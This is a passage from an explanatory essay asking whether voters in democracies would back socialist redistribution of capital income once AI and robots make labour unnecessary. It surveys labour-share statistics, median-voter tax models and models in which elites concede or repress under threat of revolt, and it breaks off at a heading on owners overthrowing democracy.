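# Democratic redistribution after automation: would voters back socialist policies once capital no longer needs labour?

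## What is being asked, and what would have to be true

Most adults in rich democracies live on their own pay, the pay of someone in their household, or pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots may one day do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. Almost all income would then go to whoever owns the machines and the land, buildings and firms around them, and most people own little of any of these. But they would still have the vote, and they would far outnumber the large owners. The question is whether majorities would vote to take over that capital or tax away most of its income, and whether they would succeed.

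Some writers expect voters to back socialist policies once capital no longer needs labour. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, suggests that voters who oppose wealth taxes while growth depends on capitalism may be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and calls government intervention of this kind "pretty likely". The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expects redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, mainly because the economy would no longer need high pay to motivate hard work.

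The opposing view questions whether democracy would last. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that ordinary people gained political power because industry needed their work, and that they would lose that power once industry no longer needed it. Owners would resist having their property voted away, and by then they might have machines for policing as well as production.

### Labour share and capital share

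Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. Full automation means that machines can do every job more cheaply than people, so that the labour share is negligible.

The United States is a long way from that, but its labour share is at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which reports Commerce Department figures, adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The share was 53.0% in 2021 and 50.9% in 2025, according to *Shares of gross domestic income* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

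The other half includes depreciation (the wearing out of equipment), taxes on production, interest, and the earnings of self-employed people, which are partly a reward for work, so shareholders receive only part of it. Published labour shares differ because statisticians treat these items differently. The measure in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, for instance, adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working. The other official American measure, for businesses outside farming, was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. According to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, this was the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000.

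AI probably explains little of the fall in labour's share of income, at least until early 2026. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026) found that the share hovered around 63% through the late twentieth century and has declined since the early 2000s. The drop after the pandemic came from falling shares within industries, not from a shift of activity towards industries that employ few people. AI could produce that pattern, but so could older causes, since the same thing happened in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012, long before ChatGPT. The timing of the recent fall also suggests that AI played a small part. Employees' share of gross domestic income fell by 3.4 percentage points between 2021 and the third quarter of 2026, but 1.3 points of that fall had happened by 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year.

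Measurement accounts for some of the decline too. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to changes in tax law that led owner-managers, many of them in medicine, finance and professional services, to report pay as profit. Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), excludes taxes on production and imports from total income, since neither workers nor owners receive them, and finds no decline since ChatGPT appeared. However, Prakken's data stop at the first quarter of 2026, and the official business measure fell almost another point in the next quarter.

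The labour share can also fall while pay rises, because it falls whenever productivity grows faster than inflation-adjusted pay. This has happened in the United States, where real hourly wages rose 3% from the end of 2019 while profits rose 50%, according to figures Bernstein quotes. American workers have so far lost ground relative to owners without becoming poorer, which is different in kind from what would happen under full automation.

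### Why machines have usually raised wages

Trammell and Patel explain the historical pattern with hammers and hands. A carpenter builds far more with a hammer than without one, but a second hammer helps only a little and a third goes unused. So as owners buy more hammers, each hammer earns less, while hands become scarcer and earn more. Economists call two such things complements. Accumulating machines has therefore tended to limit the inequality it creates, because it lowered the return on each machine and raised wages.

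Now suppose that someone invents a hammer that works without a carpenter. The thousandth such hammer builds as much as the first, and a carpenter can charge no more for an hour's work than it costs to run the hammer long enough to do the same work. Because the hammers are now substitutes for carpenters, owners can keep adding them without lowering their own returns, and nothing raises wages.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital replaces labour. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labour when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and capital's income falls by about 4.5% relative to labour's (1.05 divided by 1.10). If they use 20% more, the elasticity is about 2, and capital's income rises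 by about 9% relative to labour's (1.20 divided by 1.10). At an elasticity of exactly 1, the shares do not change. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found, robustly for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. So in the record up to 2017, when those studies end, capital and labour are complements. Prakken expects AI agents to change this, because they are near-perfect substitutes for workers in certain occupations and their price is falling fast.

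Economists disagree about whether the labour share would then fall to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution would raise the capital share, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but thinks it would reach 100% only under one of two extreme conditions. Either machines replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps accumulating for ever, which requires its return to stay above what savers demand however much capital already exists. Fast technical progress makes the second condition harder to meet in one respect, because it makes existing machines obsolete and owners have to recover the loss. Trammell and Patel reply, in effect, that automating all work would be so valuable that it is hard to believe nobody will do it.

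In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Dorrell summarises in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, wages may rise for ever if automation is slow enough. They collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and machines reach it, and they can collapse before that if automation outpaces investment in new machines. Daniel Susskind, another economist Dorrell cites, adds that people may simply prefer human teachers, artists or psychologists, though such preferences could fade as AI improves.

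This dispute affects how people would vote. If capital's share were 70%, many voters would still have wages to protect, and Albrecht argues that taxes on capital hurt workers as long as labour matters, because less investment means lower pay. If the share were 100%, voters would no longer have that reason to be cautious about taxing capital.

### Who owns the capital

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes, including both wages and other income, before redistribution. For wealth it is 0.75, and for publicly traded shares it appears to be well over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

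As of 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares, though Bernstein says more loosely that the bottom half hold none. A majority therefore own some shares, even if most of them own few, and they may not all think they have nothing to lose from a tax on capital. Real estate, typically the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Trammell and Patel doubt that this would protect them, because an ordinary house in Kansas City plays no part in building robots or running data centres, and the very rich of an automated economy would not want to buy it.

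If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel think it could settle even higher because the poor hold houses and the rich hold firms, and they use 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. These projections assume no new policy, so they describe what voters would be reacting to, not necessarily what would happen.

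### What would count as a socialist policy

Proposals for sharing the income of an automated economy differ mainly in who ends up owning the capital.

- Redistribution, in the ordinary sense, means taxes and transfers that move income or wealth from richer to poorer people while firms stay mainly in private hands.
- A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or a duty to work. Dorrell lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton among those who have endorsed it.
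- A public wealth fund is a state-run fund that holds shares and other assets and spends the returns or pays them out. Norway's oil fund is the usual example.
- Universal basic capital gives every citizen a personal stake in productive assets, as distinct from a cash payment. Trammell and Patel come close to it when they suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting from a "baby bonus" for everyone.
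- Public ownership means that the state, or the citizens as a body, hold the productive capital and receive its income.

"Socialist policies" here means public ownership of a large part of capital, or taxes on capital so high that most of its income is shared out. Ordinary welfare spending does not qualify. Whether a basic income or a wealth fund counts depends on its scale. A basic income would count if it absorbed two thirds of all capital income, but a tenth would be far too little. A wealth fund would count if it owned half of the stock market, but not if it owned a few per cent. Universal basic capital leaves ownership private, so it counts only if the taxes that fund it are high enough to share out most capital income. Trammell and Patel prefer spreading capital among many private owners to concentrating it in the state, because they think whoever holds the capital will hold the power.

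If the state is to survive full automation in its present form, it will almost certainly have to tax capital more, whatever voters think of socialism. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Without wages, that revenue would disappear, and a government that only wanted to keep its schools, army and pensions would have to raise it from capital. But a state that took the same share of national income as now would still leave most capital income with its owners, so socialist policies would require a further decision.

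### Four links

For voters to bring about socialist policies after automation, four things have to be true. People have to come to want such policies. They have to vote on that basis rather than on immigration, religion or party loyalty. The governments they elect have to enact the policies. And owners have to be unable to block or later undo them.

The answer is yes only if all four links hold. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it had held, all four would hold about 41% of the time. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but it shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

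Much of the disagreement concerns the last two links. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few technology companies might listen to them more than to its voters, a risk Dorrell raises about a basic income funded by such companies. Capital flight, the movement of investment or wealthy owners to places with lower taxes, also limits how much governments can collect. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make it worse, because a robot factory does not need a skilled local workforce and can go almost anywhere. In their example, an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the capital. At 100% a year, which very fast growth might bring, it takes one year. This could weaken the earlier links too, if voters stop wanting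 a tax because they expect it to drive investment abroad.

### Partial displacement and full automation

No democracy has gone through full automation, so nobody has observed these links under those conditions. People can observe only partial displacement, in which machines take over some jobs while most adults keep earning. In estimates that Fortune (2026) reported in January, Goldman Sachs analysts Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong found that AI could automate a quarter of American working hours. But they expected it to displace only 6% to 7% of jobs over the adoption period, with at most about a million more people unemployed at the peak, because new kinds of work would appear. Their forecast assumes that AI raises productivity by 15%, and a larger gain would presumably displace more people.

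Evidence from partial displacement is useful but can mislead in either direction. Displaced workers today are outnumbered by voters who still have jobs, and many can hope to find new work. Under full automation, nearly everyone without capital would be in the same position, which might make it much easier to assemble a majority for sharing capital. On the other hand, workers today can apply pressure outside elections. American dockworkers striking in 2024 demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They did not get it, but according to Dorrell they won protection against fully automated equipment. They could do so because the ports still needed them to come back to work.

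## Models of majority voting: what the median voter would choose

Economists have a standard model of how a self-interested majority sets taxes. Nobody can observe how people would vote in a fully automated economy, but the model is simple enough to rework without wages. The best-known version is Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), which built on papers by Thomas Romer (1975) and Kevin Roberts (1977).

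### A flat tax and an equal payment

The government's only role in this model is to tax everyone's income at the same rate and divide the revenue equally among them. Anyone with less than the mean income gets back more than they pay. This includes most voters, because a few very high incomes raise the mean above the median.

If taxes did not reduce total income, this majority would set the rate at 100% and everyone would end up with the mean income. Meltzer and Richard thought that such a theory "explains too much", since nothing in it limits redistribution. In their model, people work less when they keep less of their pay, and some stop working and live on the payment, so a higher rate shrinks taxable income. Voters take this into account, which limits the rate they choose.

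Poorer voters prefer higher tax rates. The median voter and everyone richer will therefore vote against any rate above the median voter's favourite, and the median voter and everyone poorer will vote against any rate below it. The median voter's favourite rate thus beats any alternative. This result depends on the tax being flat. According to *Efficiency, welfare and political competition*, it does not extend to graduated taxes, because the median voter's favourite schedule can lose to another one. With graduated taxes, there may be no policy that beats every other in a majority vote.

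In Meltzer and Richard's version, people differ only in how productive they are. A voter of average productivity wants no tax, and a voter who does not work wants the rate that yields the largest payment, which is below 100%. Extending the vote to poorer people makes the median voter poorer, which raises the tax. Meltzer and Richard use this to explain much of the growth of government in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The model has no capital, so nobody would have any income if nobody worked, and it cannot describe full automation as it stands. The same reasoning still works if the tax also falls on income from capital.

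It helps to replace the decision about how much to work with a fixed formula for the loss. Call the tax rate *t*, the voter's own income *y* and the mean income *m*. Let the loss from taxing be half the tax rate squared, as a fraction of mean income. At a rate of 20% the loss is 2% of mean income, and at 80% it is 32%. After tax and payment the voter has

(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*

Raising the rate by one percentage point costs the voter 1% of *y* and adds about 1% of (1 − *t*)*m* to the payment. The voter wants the rate to rise until the two are equal, at *y* = (1 − *t*)*m*. Rearranged, this gives

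*t* = 1 − *y*/*m*

A voter's preferred tax rate is one minus the ratio of their income to mean income. A voter with income at or above the mean wants no tax.

### What happens as the labour share falls

Suppose mean income is 100, everyone earns the same wage, and the median voter has a fifth of the mean capital income. At a labour share of 60%, the median voter earns 60 in wages and 8 from capital (a fifth of 40). Their income is 68, so their preferred tax rate is 32%.

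| Labour share | Voter's wage | Voter's capital income | Voter's total income | Tax chosen | Equal payment | Voter's income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 8 | 68 | 32% | 26.9 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 28 | 72% | 46.1 | 53.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 48.0 | 52.0 |

In this example, a purely selfish median voter moves from an ordinary welfare state with a 32% tax to something close to socialism, without any change of values. The final 80% tax, on income that all comes from capital, would count as a socialist policy. Most of the shift happens before automation is complete.

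Redistribution alone still leaves the median voter worse off than before, with 52 instead of 73, even at the tax rate of their choice. Automation would have to raise mean income by about 40% to make up the difference, though the increase might well be much larger.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is how much capital the median voter has. A fifth of the mean is a high estimate if capital is measured by shares. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 10% of American households owned 93% of publicly traded shares in 2023, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. The average household in the middle group therefore had about 15% of the mean holding, and the median household, at the bottom edge of that group, presumably had less. A voter with 15% of the mean capital income would choose a tax of 85% under full automation, and a voter with none would choose 100%.

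The other assumption is the size of the loss from taxation. If taxing were twice as wasteful, the chosen rate at a labour share of zero would be 40% instead of 80%. If it were a fifth less wasteful, the rate would be 100%. The chosen rate therefore depends heavily on whether taxing capital in an automated economy would do more or less damage than taxing incomes does now.

### Would redistribution become easier?

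Trammell and Patel think voters would support more redistribution after automation, as long as democracy lasts, mainly because the economy would no longer need to reward hard work. In Meltzer and Richard's model, voters limit the tax only because a higher one would lead people to work less. If machines do the work, a high tax cannot have that effect.

They also argue, following the economist Thomas Piketty, that people regard inequality from capital as less just than inequality from work, especially when the capital is inherited. A government might therefore equalise income from capital without setting a precedent for violating personal rights more generally. The median voter model leaves out such views about fairness, but they are another reason to expect voters to support redistribution.

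Public ownership might also lose one of its traditional handicaps, the need for central planning. Trammell and Patel note that even if the state owned all the capital, AI entrepreneurs could compete with one another, each responding to local prices, while the state collected the profits and paid them out. Public ownership might even increase efficiency, because large pools of capital can earn higher returns than small ones.

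But they also expect a tax on capital to slow growth much more than it does today. Growth in rich countries now comes mainly from labour-saving technology, so if people save less, the economy becomes smaller than it would have been but keeps growing at about the same rate. Once machines can build more machines without workers, saving drives growth, and a tax that reduces saving lowers the growth rate.

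Compounding makes this important to voters too. Suppose that machines return 20% a year and owners reinvest half of what they keep. Without a tax, the economy grows by 10% a year. With an 80% tax paid out to people who spend all of it, growth is 2%. If mean income starts at 100, a voter with a fifth of the mean would start with 84 under the tax and 20 without it, but after about 19 years the voter's income would be higher without the tax. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a patient median voter might want a much lower tax rate than the simple formula gives, while an elderly or impatient one might not.

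The other difficulty is capital flight, which becomes easier when a robot factory can go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel add that equipment will probably wear out or become obsolete faster, so owners can relocate simply by replacing it elsewhere. A common rule of thumb used to be that capital depreciates by 5–10% a year, but they cite an estimate of 30% for AI chips. Some capital might also operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. They conclude that, as long as countries compete for capital, the tax rate that raises the most revenue will probably be even lower than it is now.

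This weakens their claim that redistribution gets easier. The claim may hold for the whole world, or for countries that agree on a common tax, but their own reasoning about capital implies that redistribution gets harder for a country acting alone. A common tax could also become harder to agree on. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few people, so larger countries can threaten them without losing much themselves. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that did not report American account holders. An automated tax haven could outgrow the countries trying to pressure it. Trammell and Patel offer in response only a "tenuous hope" that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

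Some taxes would do less damage. A tax on land and other natural resources would not drive them abroad or reduce their supply, but their share of global income is only about 5%. A tax on large inheritances should discourage saving less than a tax on the living, because people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell also considers a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally. It would not discourage saving, because it takes the same proportion whenever owners spend. It would presumably also be harder to escape, since owners would have to move abroad themselves instead of just moving their money.

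*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites a finding by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that consumption taxes could provide much of the redistribution while the labour share is declining. In the paper's own model, a consumption tax reduces inequality in the short run, but by less than a tax aimed at capital and AI. A voter who cared only about income might still prefer the consumption tax. But it would allow ownership to become more concentrated, which Trammell and Patel want to prevent.

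### Voting on automation itself

Meltzer and Richard's voters take the technology as given, but real voters could also try to stop automation. In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025), people vote on how far firms may replace labour with capital. Each household's preference depends on how much of its income comes from labour and how much from capital. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, as it is everywhere, the median voter lives mainly on wages and chooses less automation than would maximise output. If votes were instead allocated in proportion to wealth, the result might be more automation than would maximise output. Under either voting rule, greater concentration of wealth moves automation further from the level that maximises output.

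On this view, a democracy that worked well for its median voter might reach full automation late or never. But voters would need an effective way to restrict machines, and the competition between countries that makes capital hard to tax would also make machines hard to restrict.

Voters may be more welcoming of automation if they can also vote on who gets the proceeds. *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models two parties that compete by promising both a limit on automation and a division of the surplus it creates. If automation is very productive, the winning policy allows as much of it as possible and distributes the entire surplus among the working population. Every worker then risks losing their job, but a majority can expect to end up with more than their old wage.

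If automation is only modestly productive, the outcome is much worse for the people it displaces. The majority restricts automation to protect skilled workers, including the worker of median skill, and pays nothing to the less skilled workers who lose their jobs. This is probably the models' most useful result for judging the present. A democracy's lack of generosity to displaced workers now is weak evidence of what it would do under full automation, because the median worker would then be at risk too and the majority could vote to share everything out.

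Poorer countries might follow a different path. *Electoral politics over automation in a dual economy* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models a developing country with an advanced sector and a backward one. Workers who lose advanced jobs move into the backward sector and push down wages there, so workers already in that sector also have a reason to vote against automation. If the backward sector is large, automation meets full resistance. If the advanced sector is large, a moderate amount of automation goes ahead. In between, the outcome is uncertain, and similar countries can diverge.

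*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2024) has the most detailed model of taxes. Workers spend all their income, while entrepreneurs own all the capital and save. Workers are the majority and set taxes entirely for their own benefit. When the model is fitted to the United States, they choose a long-run tax on capital income of 45.4%, compared with an actual average of 31.9% in 2007–2019, and cut the tax on wages from 23.1% to about 9%. The capital tax funds a partial basic income, paid only to workers, worth 14.6% of GDP.

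Even people with no capital would stop at 45%, because a higher rate would reduce investment and, with it, wages and later transfers. The long-run rate depends on how patient workers and entrepreneurs are, how fast capital wears out and how much the government spends on other things, but not on technology. When Atolia and colleagues simulate a wave of automation that cuts the labour share from 60% to 50%, the long-run tax stays at 45.4%. The transfer rises to 18.2% of GDP, but only because there is more capital to tax.

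During the wave, workers vote to lower the tax on capital temporarily so that entrepreneurs build machines faster. Compared with leaving tax rates alone, this adds 0.7 percentage points to the workers' gain in welfare and 21.6 points to the entrepreneurs', even though the entrepreneurs have no say. Workers also don't want a special tax on robots. They can move between tasks and share in the proceeds through the transfer, so they want production to be as efficient as possible.

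These results count against the expectation that voters would turn to socialism as the labour share falls, since a tax of 45% leaves most capital income with its owners. But Atolia and colleagues deliberately study only economies where machines cannot sustain growth on their own, which excludes full automation. Under full automation, workers would have no wages to protect and so one less reason to limit the tax on capital, although their transfers would still depend on investment.

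### Why unequal democracies do not reliably redistribute more

Meltzer and Richard's model predicts that the further the mean income rises above the median, the more a democracy will redistribute. Luo (2021) judges that the evidence has generally gone against this prediction. Luo, Pickering and Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, point out that the United States and other English-speaking countries have more unequal incomes and lower public spending than Scandinavia. They list several cross-country studies that found no significant link between inequality and the size of government, or a negative one. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, tested the prediction on American states between 1979 and 1991 and found little support for it, although Meltzer and Richard had found support in their own test.

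However, democracies have kept redistributing as inequality has risen. In *Democracy, Class Interests, and Redistribution*, Elkjær and Iversen followed eighteen rich democracies from the 1970s onwards and found that the rich are as large net contributors to the welfare state as they used to be, and that middle incomes after taxes and transfers have mostly kept pace with the average. The United States is a partial exception. Governments seem to have kept taking a similar proportion from the rich as the rich got richer, but under the median voter model the proportion should have risen.

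Elkjær and Iversen explain this by the position of the middle class. In Meltzer and Richard's model, a flat tax funds an equal payment to everyone, so neither the middle class nor the poor can gain without the other. Real governments can tax one group and pay another. A middle class that holds the balance of power will tax the rich at the rate that raises the most revenue, after allowing for the economic damage taxes do, and this rate need not change when the rich get richer. The poor benefit only to the extent that the middle class sees its interests as tied to theirs.

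Full automation would remove much of the difference between the middle class and the poor, since a good salary would no longer separate them, but differences in ownership would remain. People with a house, a pension and a few shares might still form a coalition that taxed the largest fortunes and shared none of the proceeds with people who owned nothing. Such a coalition would affect who received the money more than whether large owners paid it.

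Another explanation is that much of the welfare state is insurance. Middle-class voters support unemployment benefits, health care and pensions because they may need them, and how much they want depends on the risk and on what they stand to lose. It depends little on how rich the top 1% are. Demand for insurance against losing one's job would probably peak before full automation, while most people were still employed but could see what was coming. Afterwards, nearly everyone would have lost their job, and no employed majority would be left to pay the premiums. Owners of capital would have to fund any payments, which would be redistribution rather than insurance. People would still need insurance against illness and old age. If voters want to set up a claim on capital as a form of insurance, they will therefore find it easier to do so before most of them lose their jobs.

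Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok suggested in 2001 that people with incomes below the mean may oppose high taxes because they expect that they or their children will rise above it. This is rational only if people do rise, and mobility tends to be lower in more unequal countries. Full automation would leave even less reason for such hopes. According to Trammell and Patel, nobody could work their way up, AI would replace human entrepreneurs, and a family that spent its fortune could almost never regain it. People without much capital could still gamble on risky investments, though most would lose. People can keep hoping for a while anyway, but of these obstacles to redistribution, this seems the least likely to last.

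If poor people vote less, the median voter is richer than the median citizen and wants a lower tax. Automation may make this worse. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) studied American federal elections from 2000 to 2016 and found that turnout fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots. It did not fall in counties exposed to import competition, though the loss of income was similar. Using a survey experiment, they trace the difference to beliefs about whether government can do anything about such losses.

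So low turnout could well persist, but it might not change the outcome much. If the poorer half of Americans all stopped voting, the median voter would be a household richer than three quarters of the population. That household would still belong to the group that owns, on average, about 15% of the mean shareholding, and in the worked example it would still want a tax of around 85%. The households that own most of the shares are about a tenth of the population, so they would become a majority of voters only if turnout collapsed among nearly everyone else.

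Greco, who studies inequality together with political polarisation, notes that Meltzer and Richard's model leaves out ideology. A poor voter with conservative views may like the Democratic Party's economic policies but dislike its position on social questions. As the parties move apart on those questions, it takes a larger economic offer to win such a voter over. Full automation would make the offer much larger. In the worked example, the median voter gains about 5 from the preferred tax when the labour share is 60%, which is less than a tenth of the voter's income. When the labour share is zero, the gain is 32 on an income of 20. Some people would still vote on issues such as immigration or religion, but a party that opposed sharing capital would be asking most of its supporters to give up more than half of the income they could have had.

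The explanation most likely to hold after automation is that capital is hard to tax. Luo and colleagues add untaxable capital income to Meltzer and Richard's model. When the rich receive more of it, they work less, and taxable wages become more equal. The median voter then gains less from redistribution and chooses a lower tax, even though society has become more unequal. In fifteen OECD countries between 1960 and 2007, they found that a one-standard-deviation rise in capital income inequality was associated with a government smaller by about 2.6% of GDP. After they controlled for this, greater wage inequality was associated with larger government, as Meltzer and Richard had predicted. These estimates are rough because they had to use the top 1%'s share of total income as a proxy for capital income inequality, and that share also includes high pay.

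Capital income can be taxed, and American governments already take almost a third of it by Atolia and colleagues' figures. But supposing that it can't be taxed shows how much the worked example, where everyone earns the same wage, depends on taxing capital. If the voter in that example could tax only wages, they would prefer a rate of zero at every labour share, because they would get back no more than they paid in. Full automation would leave no wages to tax, and if Trammell and Patel are right about mobility, it would also make it harder for a country to keep capital from leaving.

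## Models in which political power depends on being needed

Meltzer and Richard's model and its successors assume that governments carry out what the majority chooses and that owners accept the result. Other models explain why owners would accept it. In these, elites share power because ordinary people could otherwise do them serious harm, so whether elites keep sharing power depends largely on how automation affects that threat.

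### Conceding votes under threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known theory of this kind, most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that occasionally organises well enough to threaten a revolution. The elite can promise to share its income, but the majority knows that the elite will have little reason to keep the promise once the threat has passed. If the threat is serious enough, the elite therefore concedes the vote, which gives the majority control of future taxes and is harder to take back than a promise.

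Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, uses this theory to explain why democracy spread with industry. Democracy threatened landowners because voters could divide up a large estate fairly easily. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from some redistribution, such as schooling for their workers. Refusing the vote was riskier for them than for landowners, because workers in cities could gather quickly, armies needed them as soldiers, and unrest could disrupt long supply chains.

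Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing, and machines might be able to put down protests. Owners would also have more to lose from democracy, since a large class living on welfare payments might well demand radical redistribution. Garfinkel would bet on democracy receding, partly because it was rare for most of the past five thousand years, but accepts that the economic theory leaves many historical cases unexplained.

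Part of the theory, however, implies that automation could leave owners of capital with less to fear from voters. If robot factories can go almost anywhere, as Trammell and Patel expect, their owners can threaten to leave more credibly than industrialists ever could.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies similar reasoning to the welfare state. On this account, rich countries introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care to prevent socialist revolution. Elites who no longer depended on workers would have no incentive to support a basic income, and might start to dismantle public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

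### Revolt in an automating economy

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) combines a model of automation with a model of revolt. Production consists of many tasks that either capital or labour can do, and firms automate a task when capital is cheaper. Owners live on income from capital, and workers on wages. Some workers then get a chance to revolt. If enough of them join, workers permanently take over the capital and share its income. Otherwise, those who joined give up their wages and gain nothing.

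Nobody knows exactly how many would be enough. Each worker has a rough private estimate and has to guess what others will do, knowing that their estimates are rough too. The worker who is exactly undecided turns out to regard every level of participation, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. From this Acemoglu and colleagues derive a simple result:

chance that the regime survives = (labour share ÷ capital share) ÷ strength of the threat

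The strength of the threat is the reward for joining a successful revolt divided by capital income per worker. If this ratio is 4, a labour share of 60% gives the regime a 38% chance of surviving each period (the labour share divided by the capital share is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375). At a labour share of 30%, the chance is 11%. Under full automation it is zero, because workers have no wages to lose.

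In this model, workers become more threatening as the economy stops needing them, because their jobs had kept them from revolting, whereas Garfinkel expects them to become less threatening. If firms automate freely, the wage stays the same however much capital accumulates, but workers still revolt because there is more and more to seize.

No single firm takes this danger into account when it automates, so firms automate more than is good for owners as a group. Suppose that owners controlled the state but could use it only to limit automation. Doubling capital income relative to wages would double what they keep if the regime survives, but halve the chance that it does. These effects cancel, so owners would do best to choose the level of automation that maximises total wages. In one story of a ruler doing something similar, the Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer who could move heavy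 columns cheaply, but refused to use the invention because the poor needed the work.

### Buying peace or paying for repression

Owners in the model can also redistribute or repress. To redistribute, they tax all income at a flat rate and spend the revenue on public services that workers lose if they revolt. Repression costs a fixed fraction of output and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to a low level. Acemoglu and colleagues call a state that makes this choice on the owners' behalf a capitalist state.

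The table compares the options for a threat of 4, assuming that workers value each dollar of public services at three dollars and that repression costs 20% of output and fails 5% of the time. The last two columns show what owners can expect to keep, after allowing for the risk of losing everything.

| Labour share | Regime survives if owners do nothing | Tax owners choose | Regime survives with that tax | Owners' expected share of output if they redistribute | If they repress |
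|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 38% | 94% | 23% | 19% |
| 30% | 11% | 44% | 54% | 21% | 48% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 38% | 19% | 76% |

At a labour share of 60%, owners do slightly better by redistributing. As the share falls, workers have less to lose and more to gain from a revolt, so owners raise the tax but still face a higher risk of revolt. Repression takes 20% of output in every row, which is half of the owners' income when capital's share is 40% but only a fifth when it is 100%. So owners switch to repression well before automation is complete. In the full model, owners also choose how far to automate, which would change exactly when they switch.

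The numbers are only illustrative, but Acemoglu and colleagues make an assumption that favours redistribution, which is that public services are worth more than twice what they cost. A basic income is worth only what it costs, so it would be a more expensive way to keep the peace.

### The long run

The main theorem describes what happens as owners save and capital accumulates. If the threat is strong, owners repress from the start. If it is intermediate, they begin by redistributing and change to repression once there is enough capital. If it is weak, they go on redistributing for as long as the regime lasts. Let *a* be what a dollar of public services is worth to workers, *f* the risk that repression fails and *r* its cost as a fraction of output. The threat is weak in this sense if it is no greater than

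*a* ÷ [4(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)]

The weak case is narrower than it looks. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only threats that redistribution cannot remove completely, which for very large amounts of capital means threats above *a*/2. A threat above *a*/2 counts as weak only if (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) is less than a half. With a 5% risk of failure, repression would have to cost more than 47% of output. The paper's examples of owners choosing redistribution over repression assume costs of 60% to 80%, which are not estimates. Few governments spend even a tenth of national income on soldiers and police, although repression also has indirect costs.

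The theorem leaves out threats that are weaker still, which are easier to deal with. If redistribution can remove the danger entirely, the same formulas imply that owners in a fully automated economy will pay for it as long as it takes less than 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) of their income, which is 24% in the table's example.

Voters do not choose a socialist policy in any of these outcomes. Under full automation, owners never choose to tax themselves more than half of capital income, and workers get the rest only through a successful revolt. In the cases the theorem covers, a revolt eventually succeeds because neither redistribution nor repression removes the risk. If repression fails 5% of the time, a regime has about an even chance of falling within fourteen periods.

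In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, firms can also invent new tasks for people to do. New jobs make a revolt less likely, so owners would benefit if firms invented more of these tasks than they do. A capitalist state would correct this shortfall whether it chose redistribution or repression, and its choice between the two does not change.

### When owners would overthrow a democracy

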